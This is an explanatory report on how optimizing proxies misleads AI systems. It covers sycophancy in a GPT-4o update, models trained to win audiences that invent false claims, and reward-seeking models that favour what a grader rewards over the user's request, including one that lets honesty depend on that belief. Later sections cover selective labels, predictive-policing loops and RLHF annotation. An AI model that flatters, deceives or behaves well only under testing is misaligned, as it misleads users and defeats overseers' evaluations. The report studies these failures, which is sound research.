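J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate

The best-looking behaviour has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best behaviour, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must therefore be larger too, which can happen only if the evaluator overestimates more (deceptive inflation) or underestimates less, which counts as overjustification here because the real result is worse.

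This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive. The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data and full optimization, and it doesn't predict how large either fault will be. Designers who knew exactly what evaluators infer from each log could correct for it, and this correction produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. But sometimes two different sets of preferences would lead an evaluator to give identical ratings, and then no amount of rating data can reveal which set is the real one.

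### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot users can read the whole answer, but they usually rate it before they know whether the advice was good. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term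 feedback.

Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company's guidelines for the model discouraged it. OpenAI relied on the positive results and released the model. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

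OpenAI reported no measurements of sycophancy from before and after the update, and it had changed several things at once, so the episode isn't a controlled test of how thumbs-up ratings affect a model. It does show that the measures used to train a model and to check it can fail in the same way. The trial users who approved of the new model were giving much the same kind of feedback that had helped shape it.

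Sycophancy could be measured. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems but hadn't made their work part of the release process. After the episode, it added a check for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases based on expert judgment, even when the metrics look good.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) compared two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, before and after training them to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 fictional people, who each read two competing messages and chose one. Training made the models more likely to write messages like the winning ones. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

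The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them. El and Zou then had GPT-4o compare each message with its source to look for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the version that included comments:

| What the model wrote | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with false or misleading claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
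| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus the 50% that would mean a tie. In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers couldn't know that, so the invented detail could only help. The models made such claims despite instructions to stay truthful. After training, both models also used populist rhetoric more often in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

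Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou report that misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. But the training was brief, a single pass over about a thousand examples, and the gains in win rate were modest too. Human readers confirmed one of those gains, preferring the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

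In the last row, by contrast, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate, so competition for attention doesn't always reward falsehood. Llama started with far more false posts than Qwen, but after training both models had similar rates, around 5%. Perhaps this audience favoured a style in which about that share of posts is false, and training moved both models toward it, but two models are too few to tell.

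### When unmeasured qualities improve

An equation from evolutionary biology helps explain why the results can go either way. The *Price equation* describes how the average of some trait changes in a population when some members leave more descendants than others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that it also applies to reinforcement learning, where the population is the set of answers a model might give and training makes the rewarded answers more common. In its simplest form, the equation is:

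change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and selection weight ÷ average selection weight

The selection weight measures how strongly training favours an answer. The covariance is positive if favoured answers tend to have more of the trait and negative if they tend to have less.

Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a programming problem, and 50 of them pass the tests. Of the passing solutions, 30 have clear documentation, compared with 20 of the failing ones, so half of all the solutions are well documented. If training keeps only the solutions that pass, that share rises to 60%, even though nobody rewarded documentation. It would fall to 40% if the numbers were reversed, and stay the same if documentation were equally common in both groups. Soubki and colleagues tested their version of the equation on language models trained with GRPO, a method that scores several answers to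 the same prompt against each other. The equation's estimates closely tracked how the traits changed.

The Price equation describes a single step of optimization, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes where optimization ends up. The correlation can change during training. Early on, a model that understands a problem better may write code that is both more correct and clearer. Later, when it already solves most problems properly, it may also raise its score by exploiting gaps in the tests. That would fit the 2022 experiment with reward models, where the large model's score rose before it fell.

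METR's maintainers did find improvement in code quality, which the tests don't measure. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes they approved hardly rose, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR found only weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error.

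It isn't clear whether code quality improved as a by-product of better programming or because developers started to reward it. Another language model can read a program and score its clarity. METR suggests that if such judges work well enough, the gap between test results and real usefulness may not last. Clarity would then be measured, and the remaining question would be which other qualities the judge misses.

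Rewarding models for good conduct provides a clearer case of improvement beyond the training signal. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result with open models. They rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic situations. The model then showed those traits in subjects the training hadn't covered and did better on separate tests of alignment. It was also more resistant to prompts meant to push it into a harmful persona. Apparently, many kinds of good behaviour in this model have something in common, so rewarding some of them strengthens others.

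Samyani and Jozdien found a much weaker effect in the other models they tried. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that the newer ones had less room for improvement. Even in the successful case, the traits they rewarded were close to the ones they tested. Truthfulness in medicine predicts truthfulness in law better than passing a test suite predicts good documentation.

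### Learning what the grader wants

A model could do everything described so far without representing a grader. If flattery gets thumbs-up ratings, training makes flattery more common, just as it taught the thermostat when to turn on the heater. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if the user asked for something else. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

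*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training version of an OpenAI model. The user asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered 4.

To measure this tendency, the team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about their graders. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and the model's developers prefer another. They trained a second copy on the same material with the preferences reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on the method, explains why the two preferences must conflict. A model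 that learned only that graders like a certain style might use it because it concluded that users like that style too.

The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style. If the first copy uses it in 70% of programs when the grader likes it and the developers don't, and the second uses it in 40% when the preferences are reversed, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour.

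Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to be larger in later versions. The gap stayed small when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers. The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. One model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

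In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The late version of o3 was far more likely than the early one to let its honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. The same difference appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Reward-seeking would make it harder to discover what training has neglected. METR's reviewers could find poor documentation by reading the code, because the agent had no reason to treat them differently from anyone else. But a reward-seeking model that suspects it is being tested for honesty will behave honestly as long as it believes the test rewards honesty, so its good score is little evidence of what it would do when nobody is checking.

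One proposed reason reward-seeking grows is that developers train models on more and more kinds of task. Suppose a training run can reward 10,000 attempts. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn about 1,000 of those rewards if there are ten kinds, but only about ten if there are a thousand. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, so it could still earn all 10,000. Using a simplified mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments against measurements.

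A model that tries to do what the user really wants can also earn reward on every task. It earns as much as a reward-seeking model where the grader is right, and less only where the grader is wrong. So the argument from variety doesn't by itself show that varied training produces reward-seekers. The outcome also depends on how often graders make mistakes that a model can anticipate, and on which strategy the model initially leans toward.

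The o3 result may not hold for other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its training with verifiable rewards. The grader effect didn't appear. This suggests that verifiable rewards aren't enough on their own to produce reward-seeking, though one small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original finding. The results might differ because of how long or how varied the training was, or because of what each model was like before it.

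## How do missing people and missing outcomes mislead a system that acts on data?

Missing data about people often can't be recovered later. A customer who closes an account doesn't get the next survey, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Whether such gaps mislead a system depends more on why they occur than on how many there are.

### Three kinds of missing data

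Suppose a company has 1,000 users and half of them are satisfied. It sends everyone a survey, and 40% of the satisfied users reply, but only 10% of the dissatisfied ones do. The company gets 200 satisfied replies and 50 dissatisfied ones, so the survey shows 80% satisfaction.

Statisticians sort gaps like this by cause. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which is about when an analyst can ignore the process that made data missing. Let X be the value that may be missing, here a user's satisfaction, and let Z be what the company knows about everybody, such as their age. Let R be 1 if the company sees X and 0 if it doesn't.

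Data are *missing completely at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1), meaning everyone has the same chance of replying. If every user had a 25% chance of replying, whatever their opinion, the company would get about 125 replies of each kind, and the survey would correctly show about 50%.

Data are *missing at random* if P(R = 1 | X, Z) = P(R = 1 | Z). Here, this means that among users of the same age, the satisfied and the dissatisfied reply equally often. The name is confusing because the chance of replying can still vary a lot with age. Suppose 80% of the 500 older users are satisfied, but only 20% of the 500 younger ones. If 40% of older users reply and 10% of younger ones do, 68% of the replies will come from satisfied users. But the replies are accurate within each age group, so the company can average 80% and 20% to recover the true figure of 50%.

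Data are *missing not at random* if the chance of seeing X depends on X itself, even among people with the same Z. The original survey fits this definition unless something the company knows about its users explains why the unhappy ones don't respond.

Writers on statistics have used these terms loosely. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper didn't mention "missing completely at random", and that its "missing at random" condition covered only the pattern of gaps that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred.

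The company can't tell from the replies alone which kind of gap it has. If 80% of users were satisfied and a quarter of each group replied, it would receive the same 200 happy replies and 50 unhappy ones. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, therefore recommend repeating an analysis under several plausible assumptions about the gaps. With no assumptions, the 750 silent users might all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 20% to 95%.

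### When gaps do no damage

Data that are missing completely at random make estimates less precise but don't bias them. Some larger and less random gaps don't cause bias either, depending on the question. For example, an analyst can use only the complete records to estimate how an outcome depends on other variables, and the answer is valid as long as the chance of a record being complete doesn't depend on the outcome, given those variables.

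Carpenter and Smuk give the example of a study of whether sharing a bed with a baby raises the risk of sudden infant death. It pooled five earlier studies, with 1,472 deaths and 4,679 comparison babies, and had to adjust for the parents' use of alcohol and drugs. Three of the five had not collected that information, so about 60% of the data lacked it. But the researchers had decided not to collect it when they designed those studies, before they knew which babies had died. Once the analysis accounted for which study each baby came from, whether the information was missing was unrelated to the outcome, and the complete records could still give a sound estimate.

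Missing data also does no harm if having it wouldn't change the decision. A company that would repair its broken login page whether customer satisfaction was 20% or 95% doesn't need a better survey first.

### Raising a score by losing people

Now suppose 300 of the dissatisfied users leave. The 200 who remain send 20 replies and the satisfied users still send 200, so the survey's satisfaction rate rises from 80% to 91% even though nobody is any happier.

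The company would have to win over about 214 of its 500 dissatisfied users to get the same survey result by improving its product. An optimizer scored on the survey would favor making the complaints line harder to reach if that drove away 300 of those users at lower cost.

The incentive would remain even if every user responded. Departures would still raise measured satisfaction from 50% to 71%, because users who leave are no longer counted in either the complaints or the total. To remove it, the company would have to keep counting users after they leave. Chatbot ratings have the same weakness, since they come only from people who still use the chatbot and choose to rate it.

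This incentive is stronger than the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, because losing dissatisfied people raises the score even if it frees up no resources.

### When a decision hides the outcome

The economist James Heckman modelled a related problem in the 1970s. Researchers wanted to know what wages people could earn, but saw wages only for people who had taken jobs. Heckman's model has two equations. A person's potential wage is Y = βx + ε, where x covers known facts such as schooling and ε covers everything else. The wage enters the data only if γz + u is above zero, where z covers known influences on whether the person works and u covers the unknown ones. People with unusually good offers are more likely to accept them, so ε and u tend to rise together, and the wages in the data are too high:

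average observed wage = βx + ρσλ(γz)

Here ρ is the correlation between ε and u, σ is the spread of ε, and λ grows as the chance of working falls. Suppose ρσ is $5 an hour. The average observed wage then overstates what the whole group could earn by about $1 in a group where 90% of people work, and by about $4 in a group where half do.

Heckman's method estimates λ for each person from the data on who works, then subtracts its effect. For the correction to be convincing, researchers need a variable that affects whether people work but not what they could earn. They also have to assume a particular shape for the errors, usually a bell curve, and they can't check that assumption for people whose wages they never see.

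Machine learning researchers usually use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, describes how selective labels make it difficult to compare a model with human decision-makers.

A hypothetical lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $900 on each default. It breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay, so it approves only applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is above 90%. Its model correctly predicts 95% for applicants from group A. It predicts 85% for group B, perhaps because the few group B borrowers in its training data took out their loans just before a recession. In fact, 95% of group B would also repay.

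The lender approves 1,000 applicants from group A, and 950 of them repay, as predicted. It rejects all 200 applicants from group B, so it never learns whether they would have repaid, and it trains next year's model on data that still put their repayment rate at 85%. Its accuracy report covers only the loans it made, so it shows no error. Lending to group B would have earned $19,000 on 190 good loans and lost $9,000 on ten defaults, so the lender gave up $10,000 of profit, but this loss doesn't appear in its accounts.

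If the model had made the opposite mistake, predicting 95% for a group in which 85% repay, the lender would have made the loans, seen the defaults and revised the estimate. So the lender finds out when the model has been too optimistic about a group but not when it has been too pessimistic.

Anyone can see that the lender approves everyone in group A and no one in group B, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a gap in approval rates can be measured without repayment data. But the gap doesn't show whether the two groups would have repaid at the same rate. The lender could fill in the missing repayments with a model's predictions, but if it uses the model that caused the problem, it will just get the same 85% figure again. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that researchers have found that testing lending algorithms on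 approved applicants systematically misstates both their accuracy and their fairness for applicants as a whole.

Selective labels can also make a model's predictions too optimistic. Suppose a loan officer interviews 100 people with almost no credit history and approves the 20 who seem most reliable, and 19 of them repay. The records contain the thin credit files but not the officer's impressions. A model trained on these records would predict that 95% of people with thin files repay, and it would approve all 100, including the 80 the officer turned down.

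### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

Lakkaraju and colleagues' answer, called *contraction*, relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose judges each receive a similar mix of 1,000 defendants. The most lenient judge releases 900 and a stricter one releases 800. To test a model, researchers take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 100 that the model rates as riskiest. They compare the remaining 800 with the 800 the stricter judge released. If fewer of the model's 800 reoffend or miss their court dates, its selections were better. Researchers can make this comparison without guessing what the jailed defendants would have done.

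In 2018, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences between judges in this way to study bail in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could cut misconduct before trial by up to about 25% without jailing more people. So selective labels don't always prevent a fair test. But contraction can't assess anyone whom even the most lenient judge would jail, and it can't help group B if every lender turns its members down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections for selection often fail here even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. It suggests using the experts' agreement as a stand-in for the missing outcome. That seems reasonable if the experts agree because the cases are clear, but if they all share the mistake about group B, it would make that mistake permanent.

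Recent work is more explicit about how much the data can support. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who knew things missing from the records. In that case, for certain measures of error, the data give only a range for an algorithm's performance. To get a single figure, researchers must assume that the outcomes are missing at random given the records, and that every kind of person had some chance of release. Group B does not meet the second assumption. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for the same basic problem, that the data for judging a new system come from the system it would replace.

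Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already suspect of having it, so a model tested only on those patients may perform quite differently on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), which studies models that detect heart emergencies from electrocardiograms, traces this problem to a 1983 paper on *verification bias*.

Treatment decisions can prevent an outcome from being observed. If doctors withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, nobody will find out whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) handles such patients separately and compares a model's predictions for them with experts' guesses about what would have happened. This keeps the evaluation from ignoring these patients, but the experts may share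 the beliefs that led the doctors to stop treatment.

A model can also change the people it selects from. Once a lender's rule is public, some applicants will adjust their finances to meet it and others will stop applying. Researchers call prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts *performative prediction*. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this effect with outcomes that appear only for accepted applicants. In that case, a lender that retrains only on its borrowers learns from a group that its previous model both selected and changed.

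### The optimizer's curse

Gaps in the data also matter when a system has some information about every option, but much less about some than about others. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler described what they called the *optimizer's curse*. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, that option will turn out worse than its estimate:

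E[estimate of the chosen option − its true value] ≥ 0

This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, with the estimate as the proxy. It applies even though each estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will average about 0.85.

The effect is greatest where there is little data. Suppose ten suppliers each have a true value of 50 points. The buyer has long records for five of them, and its estimates for those are typically off by 1 point. It has short records for the other five, and those estimates are typically off by 5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 56, and it will usually belong to a supplier with a short record.

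Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what the buyer would have expected beforehand, and to move it further when there is less evidence. Suppose suppliers' true values typically vary by 2 points around 50. An estimate of 60 for a little-known supplier then drops to about 51.4, while an estimate of 53 for a well-known one drops only to 52.4, so the well-known supplier becomes the better choice. The drawback is that the buyer will rate a little-known supplier as nearly average even if it is excellent.

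The curse leads a system to select too many people about whom it has little data, but their advantage doesn't last if the system only learns about the people it selects. When it overrates a little-known group, it selects the group, gets worse results than it predicted and lowers its estimate. It never selects a group it underrates, so that estimate stays too low. Over time, the remaining errors about little-known groups will mostly be underestimates.

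### Health costs in place of health

Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to those with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined one widely used product with data from a large academic hospital, covering 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost as candidates for the programme.

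At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The reasons probably include barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. Care that a patient needed but never received produced no claim, so the software counted the patient as healthier.

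Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced it by 84%.

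The developers could make that repair by changing the target, without collecting new data, because the hospital had records of health as well as spending. The repair still leaves gaps, because the count of chronic conditions also misses any condition that no doctor has diagnosed. Everyone in the study had insurance, so we can't draw conclusions from it about people without insurance.

### Police records and patrols

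In predictive policing, missing data can lead to a neighbourhood getting too much attention rather than too little. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the process as drawing balls from an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one neighbourhood and black balls for those in another. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, but no ball is added for the neighbourhood the officer didn't visit.

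If crime is equally common in both neighbourhoods and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run split of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so it doesn't show that the crime rates are equal. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second, although a proportional split would send only about 52% there.

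Ensign and colleagues then used crime records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, to compare patrols in the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Splitting patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% to one neighbourhood, but the urn model sent 100% there. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, patrol rates varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level.

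Residents also report crimes, whether or not police are patrolling nearby. Ensign and colleagues prove that these reports reduce the error but don't eliminate it, though the reduction is large in their urn model. If reports and discoveries count equally, their formula gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. However, this result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this one of their most crucial assumptions, and there is considerable evidence against it. They also corrected the simulations by discarding more of the discovered crimes from places the police visit more often, which is a form of reweighting.

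These results come from models and simulations, so they show how a feedback loop can arise, but not how large it was in any real police department. In these models the neighbourhood with the most data gets the excess patrols, whereas the lender harms the group it has no data on.

### Choosing who gets aid in Togo

Incomplete data can still be the best available. When Covid-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government set up an emergency cash programme called Novissi, but it had no register of household incomes and its last census was nine years old. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped expand the programme to rural areas, as they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. They then surveyed a sample of phone subscribers, trained a model to predict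 poverty from patterns of phone use, and applied it to the other subscribers.

The budget covered 29% of people in those cantons, so Aiken and colleagues measured how many of the poorest 29% each method would have missed. They also used data from an earlier household survey to simulate a national programme.

| How the programme chooses people | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, national simulation |
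|---|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone data | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Full register of household circumstances | not tested | 37% |

In the rural programme, the phone model missed fewer poor people than any other method the government could have used at the time. The original rule did worse than a lottery. Nationally, paying people in the poorest occupation, farming, worked slightly better than the phone model. A complete, up-to-date register would have worked better than both, but Togo didn't have one. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, the model lost nearly all of its lead over choosing by area.

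People without phones couldn't receive Novissi because it paid through mobile money. They also aren't counted in the 53%, because the survey behind that figure covered only phone subscribers. If there were 25 equally poor people without phones for every 100 of the poorest subscribers, the programme would reach 47 of those 125 people and miss 62%. The comparison between methods would still be useful, since each would have paid people by phone, but it can't show how the phone model compares with handing out cash in person.

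### Exclusion as a separate harm

The economist Catherine Tucker (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* that regulators should treat failures like this as a separate kind of harm, as important as bias. *Algorithmic exclusion* is her term for when a system has too little data about a person to produce any output. She compares it to a satnav in a tunnel, which can't give directions without a location, even if its map is perfect.

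Her main argument is that checks for bias look at a system's predictions, so they miss the people it makes no predictions about. An auditor might find that a lender's software approves the same share of scored applicants from every race, while many poorer applicants never get a score because they have no formal work history. In the United States, credit scores have traditionally counted mortgage payments but not rent, so twenty years of on-time rent may do little for a tenant's score. A firm could even evade an audit of its predictions by not making the ones that might reveal bias.

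Tucker argues that statistical methods for filling in missing values need some information about the person, and that in many cases there is "no row in the dataset" at all. In her research on consumer data, firms' systems usually returned nothing rather than attempting sophisticated estimates.

Being left out of the data isn't always bad for people, though. Tucker would make exceptions for people who deliberately avoid leaving data, and for systems that exist to penalize the people they identify, such as software that immigration authorities use to find undocumented residents. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, go further and deny that including everyone should be the goal, because they think whether to include people depends on who benefits from the technology. The Oakland simulations support this caution, since a neighbourhood gains nothing from having more of its minor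 drug offences on record.

Exclusion seems worth separating from bias because the remedies differ. Correcting a biased score requires a better prediction, while a tenant without a score may need someone to record their rent payments. Tucker also expects exclusion to be easier to audit, since software can flag every case with a missing required input. That check would catch the tenant who applies for a loan and gets no score, but it would miss a Togolese farmer without a phone, or the callers who gave up on the clinic's English-only menu, because they never submitted an application that software could flag.

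## Whose values go unrecorded when models learn from human feedback?

People who rate a chatbot's answers contribute to its training data, but much of what they care about may go unrecorded. Values can be lost when developers choose whom to ask and what to show them, when raters have to pick the better of two answers, or when training combines all their choices into one reward model.

### Who gets asked

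The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". They wrote the labelling instructions and answered annotators' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. They also screened annotators, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the "extension" model, because annotators extend the designers' judgment to more examples. Screening suits that purpose, but it makes the data a poor guide to public opinion because it disproportionately excludes people who disagree with the researchers.

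Other developers disclose less. Google says in its reports on its Gemini models that it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' published documents, it is unclear whether that included preference data, and Google did not report how many comparisons it collected.

Many preference judgments come from a very small pool of annotators, some of them the developer's own staff, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Asking for volunteers widens the pool unevenly. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to one dataset in 35 languages, but half of it was in English, a fifth in German and a tenth in Spanish. Some developers have another language model make the comparisons, so the values recorded depend on that model and whoever writes its instructions.

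Meta recruited more deliberately for its Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). Meta collected comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who made a median of 67 each. It instructed them to give their own opinions, whereas annotators often have to apply a rubric.

### Which prompts and answers they compare

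Chatbot users who write their own prompts also choose which topics they give feedback on. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more niche questions than other people and like answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that niche medical questions call for jargon. It would then be wrong about what a frightened patient asking the same question wants.

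Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem using a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, and the two halves contained different kinds of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels for how each comparison might have been judged under the other goal. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons, with each simulated annotator's goal given as an input.

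When each kind of annotator saw only their usual kind of prompt, the simplest model predicted 64.1% of choices on usual prompts and 54.9% on unusual ones. Guessing would get 50%. With prompts assigned at random, the figures were 60.9% and 60.0%. A model designed to ignore clues about the type of prompt predicted 58.9% of choices on unusual prompts when these made up a tenth of the training data, but only 53.5% when the data included none. Real developers usually don't know their users' goals, so they face a harder problem than the one in this experiment.

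A value can also go unrecorded when annotators never have to choose between it and another value. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated annotators who gave truthfulness 25% of the weight and following instructions 75%. In the dataset they used, answers that did well on one quality usually did well on the other. At about that level of correlation, a reward model correctly predicted 67.8% of choices between answers like those in its training data, but only 59.7% when one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

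### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what people say when they can use their own words. Their material came from PRISM, an earlier survey in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. One researcher read every reply and recorded which values it mentioned. These are some of the counts:

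| Value | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on what the AI will discuss | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |
| Protecting the environment | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Truthfulness came up in 49% of replies, and no other value came up in even a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present every side, some wanted it to follow expert consensus, and some wanted facts that "political correctness" might suppress. Many preferences also came with conditions, such as never sounding human unless the user asks. Clicking on the more formal of two answers doesn't convey these meanings or conditions.

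Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Rewarding such a choice would push a model away from the value that survey respondents mentioned most.

The survey replies averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first and may omit things people take for granted. A second person coded a tenth of the replies and agreed with the first only moderately (a κ of 0.49, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). The sample also includes few people from the Global South. Some of the lost conditions are probably recoverable, because a reward model receives the prompt along with the answer and can learn that people want human-sounding dialogue when they ask for a story.

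A single choice also doesn't show how strongly someone feels. If annotators split evenly between two answers, the data look the same whether nobody cares much or two opposing groups care intensely, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Under some assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to distinguish these cases. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for asking people about three answers at a time.

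### How training turns choices into a vote

A standard reward model gives each answer a score r and uses the scores to predict people's choices:

chance that someone prefers a to b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If annotators disagree because they want different things, one set of scores can't describe them all, so training produces a compromise.

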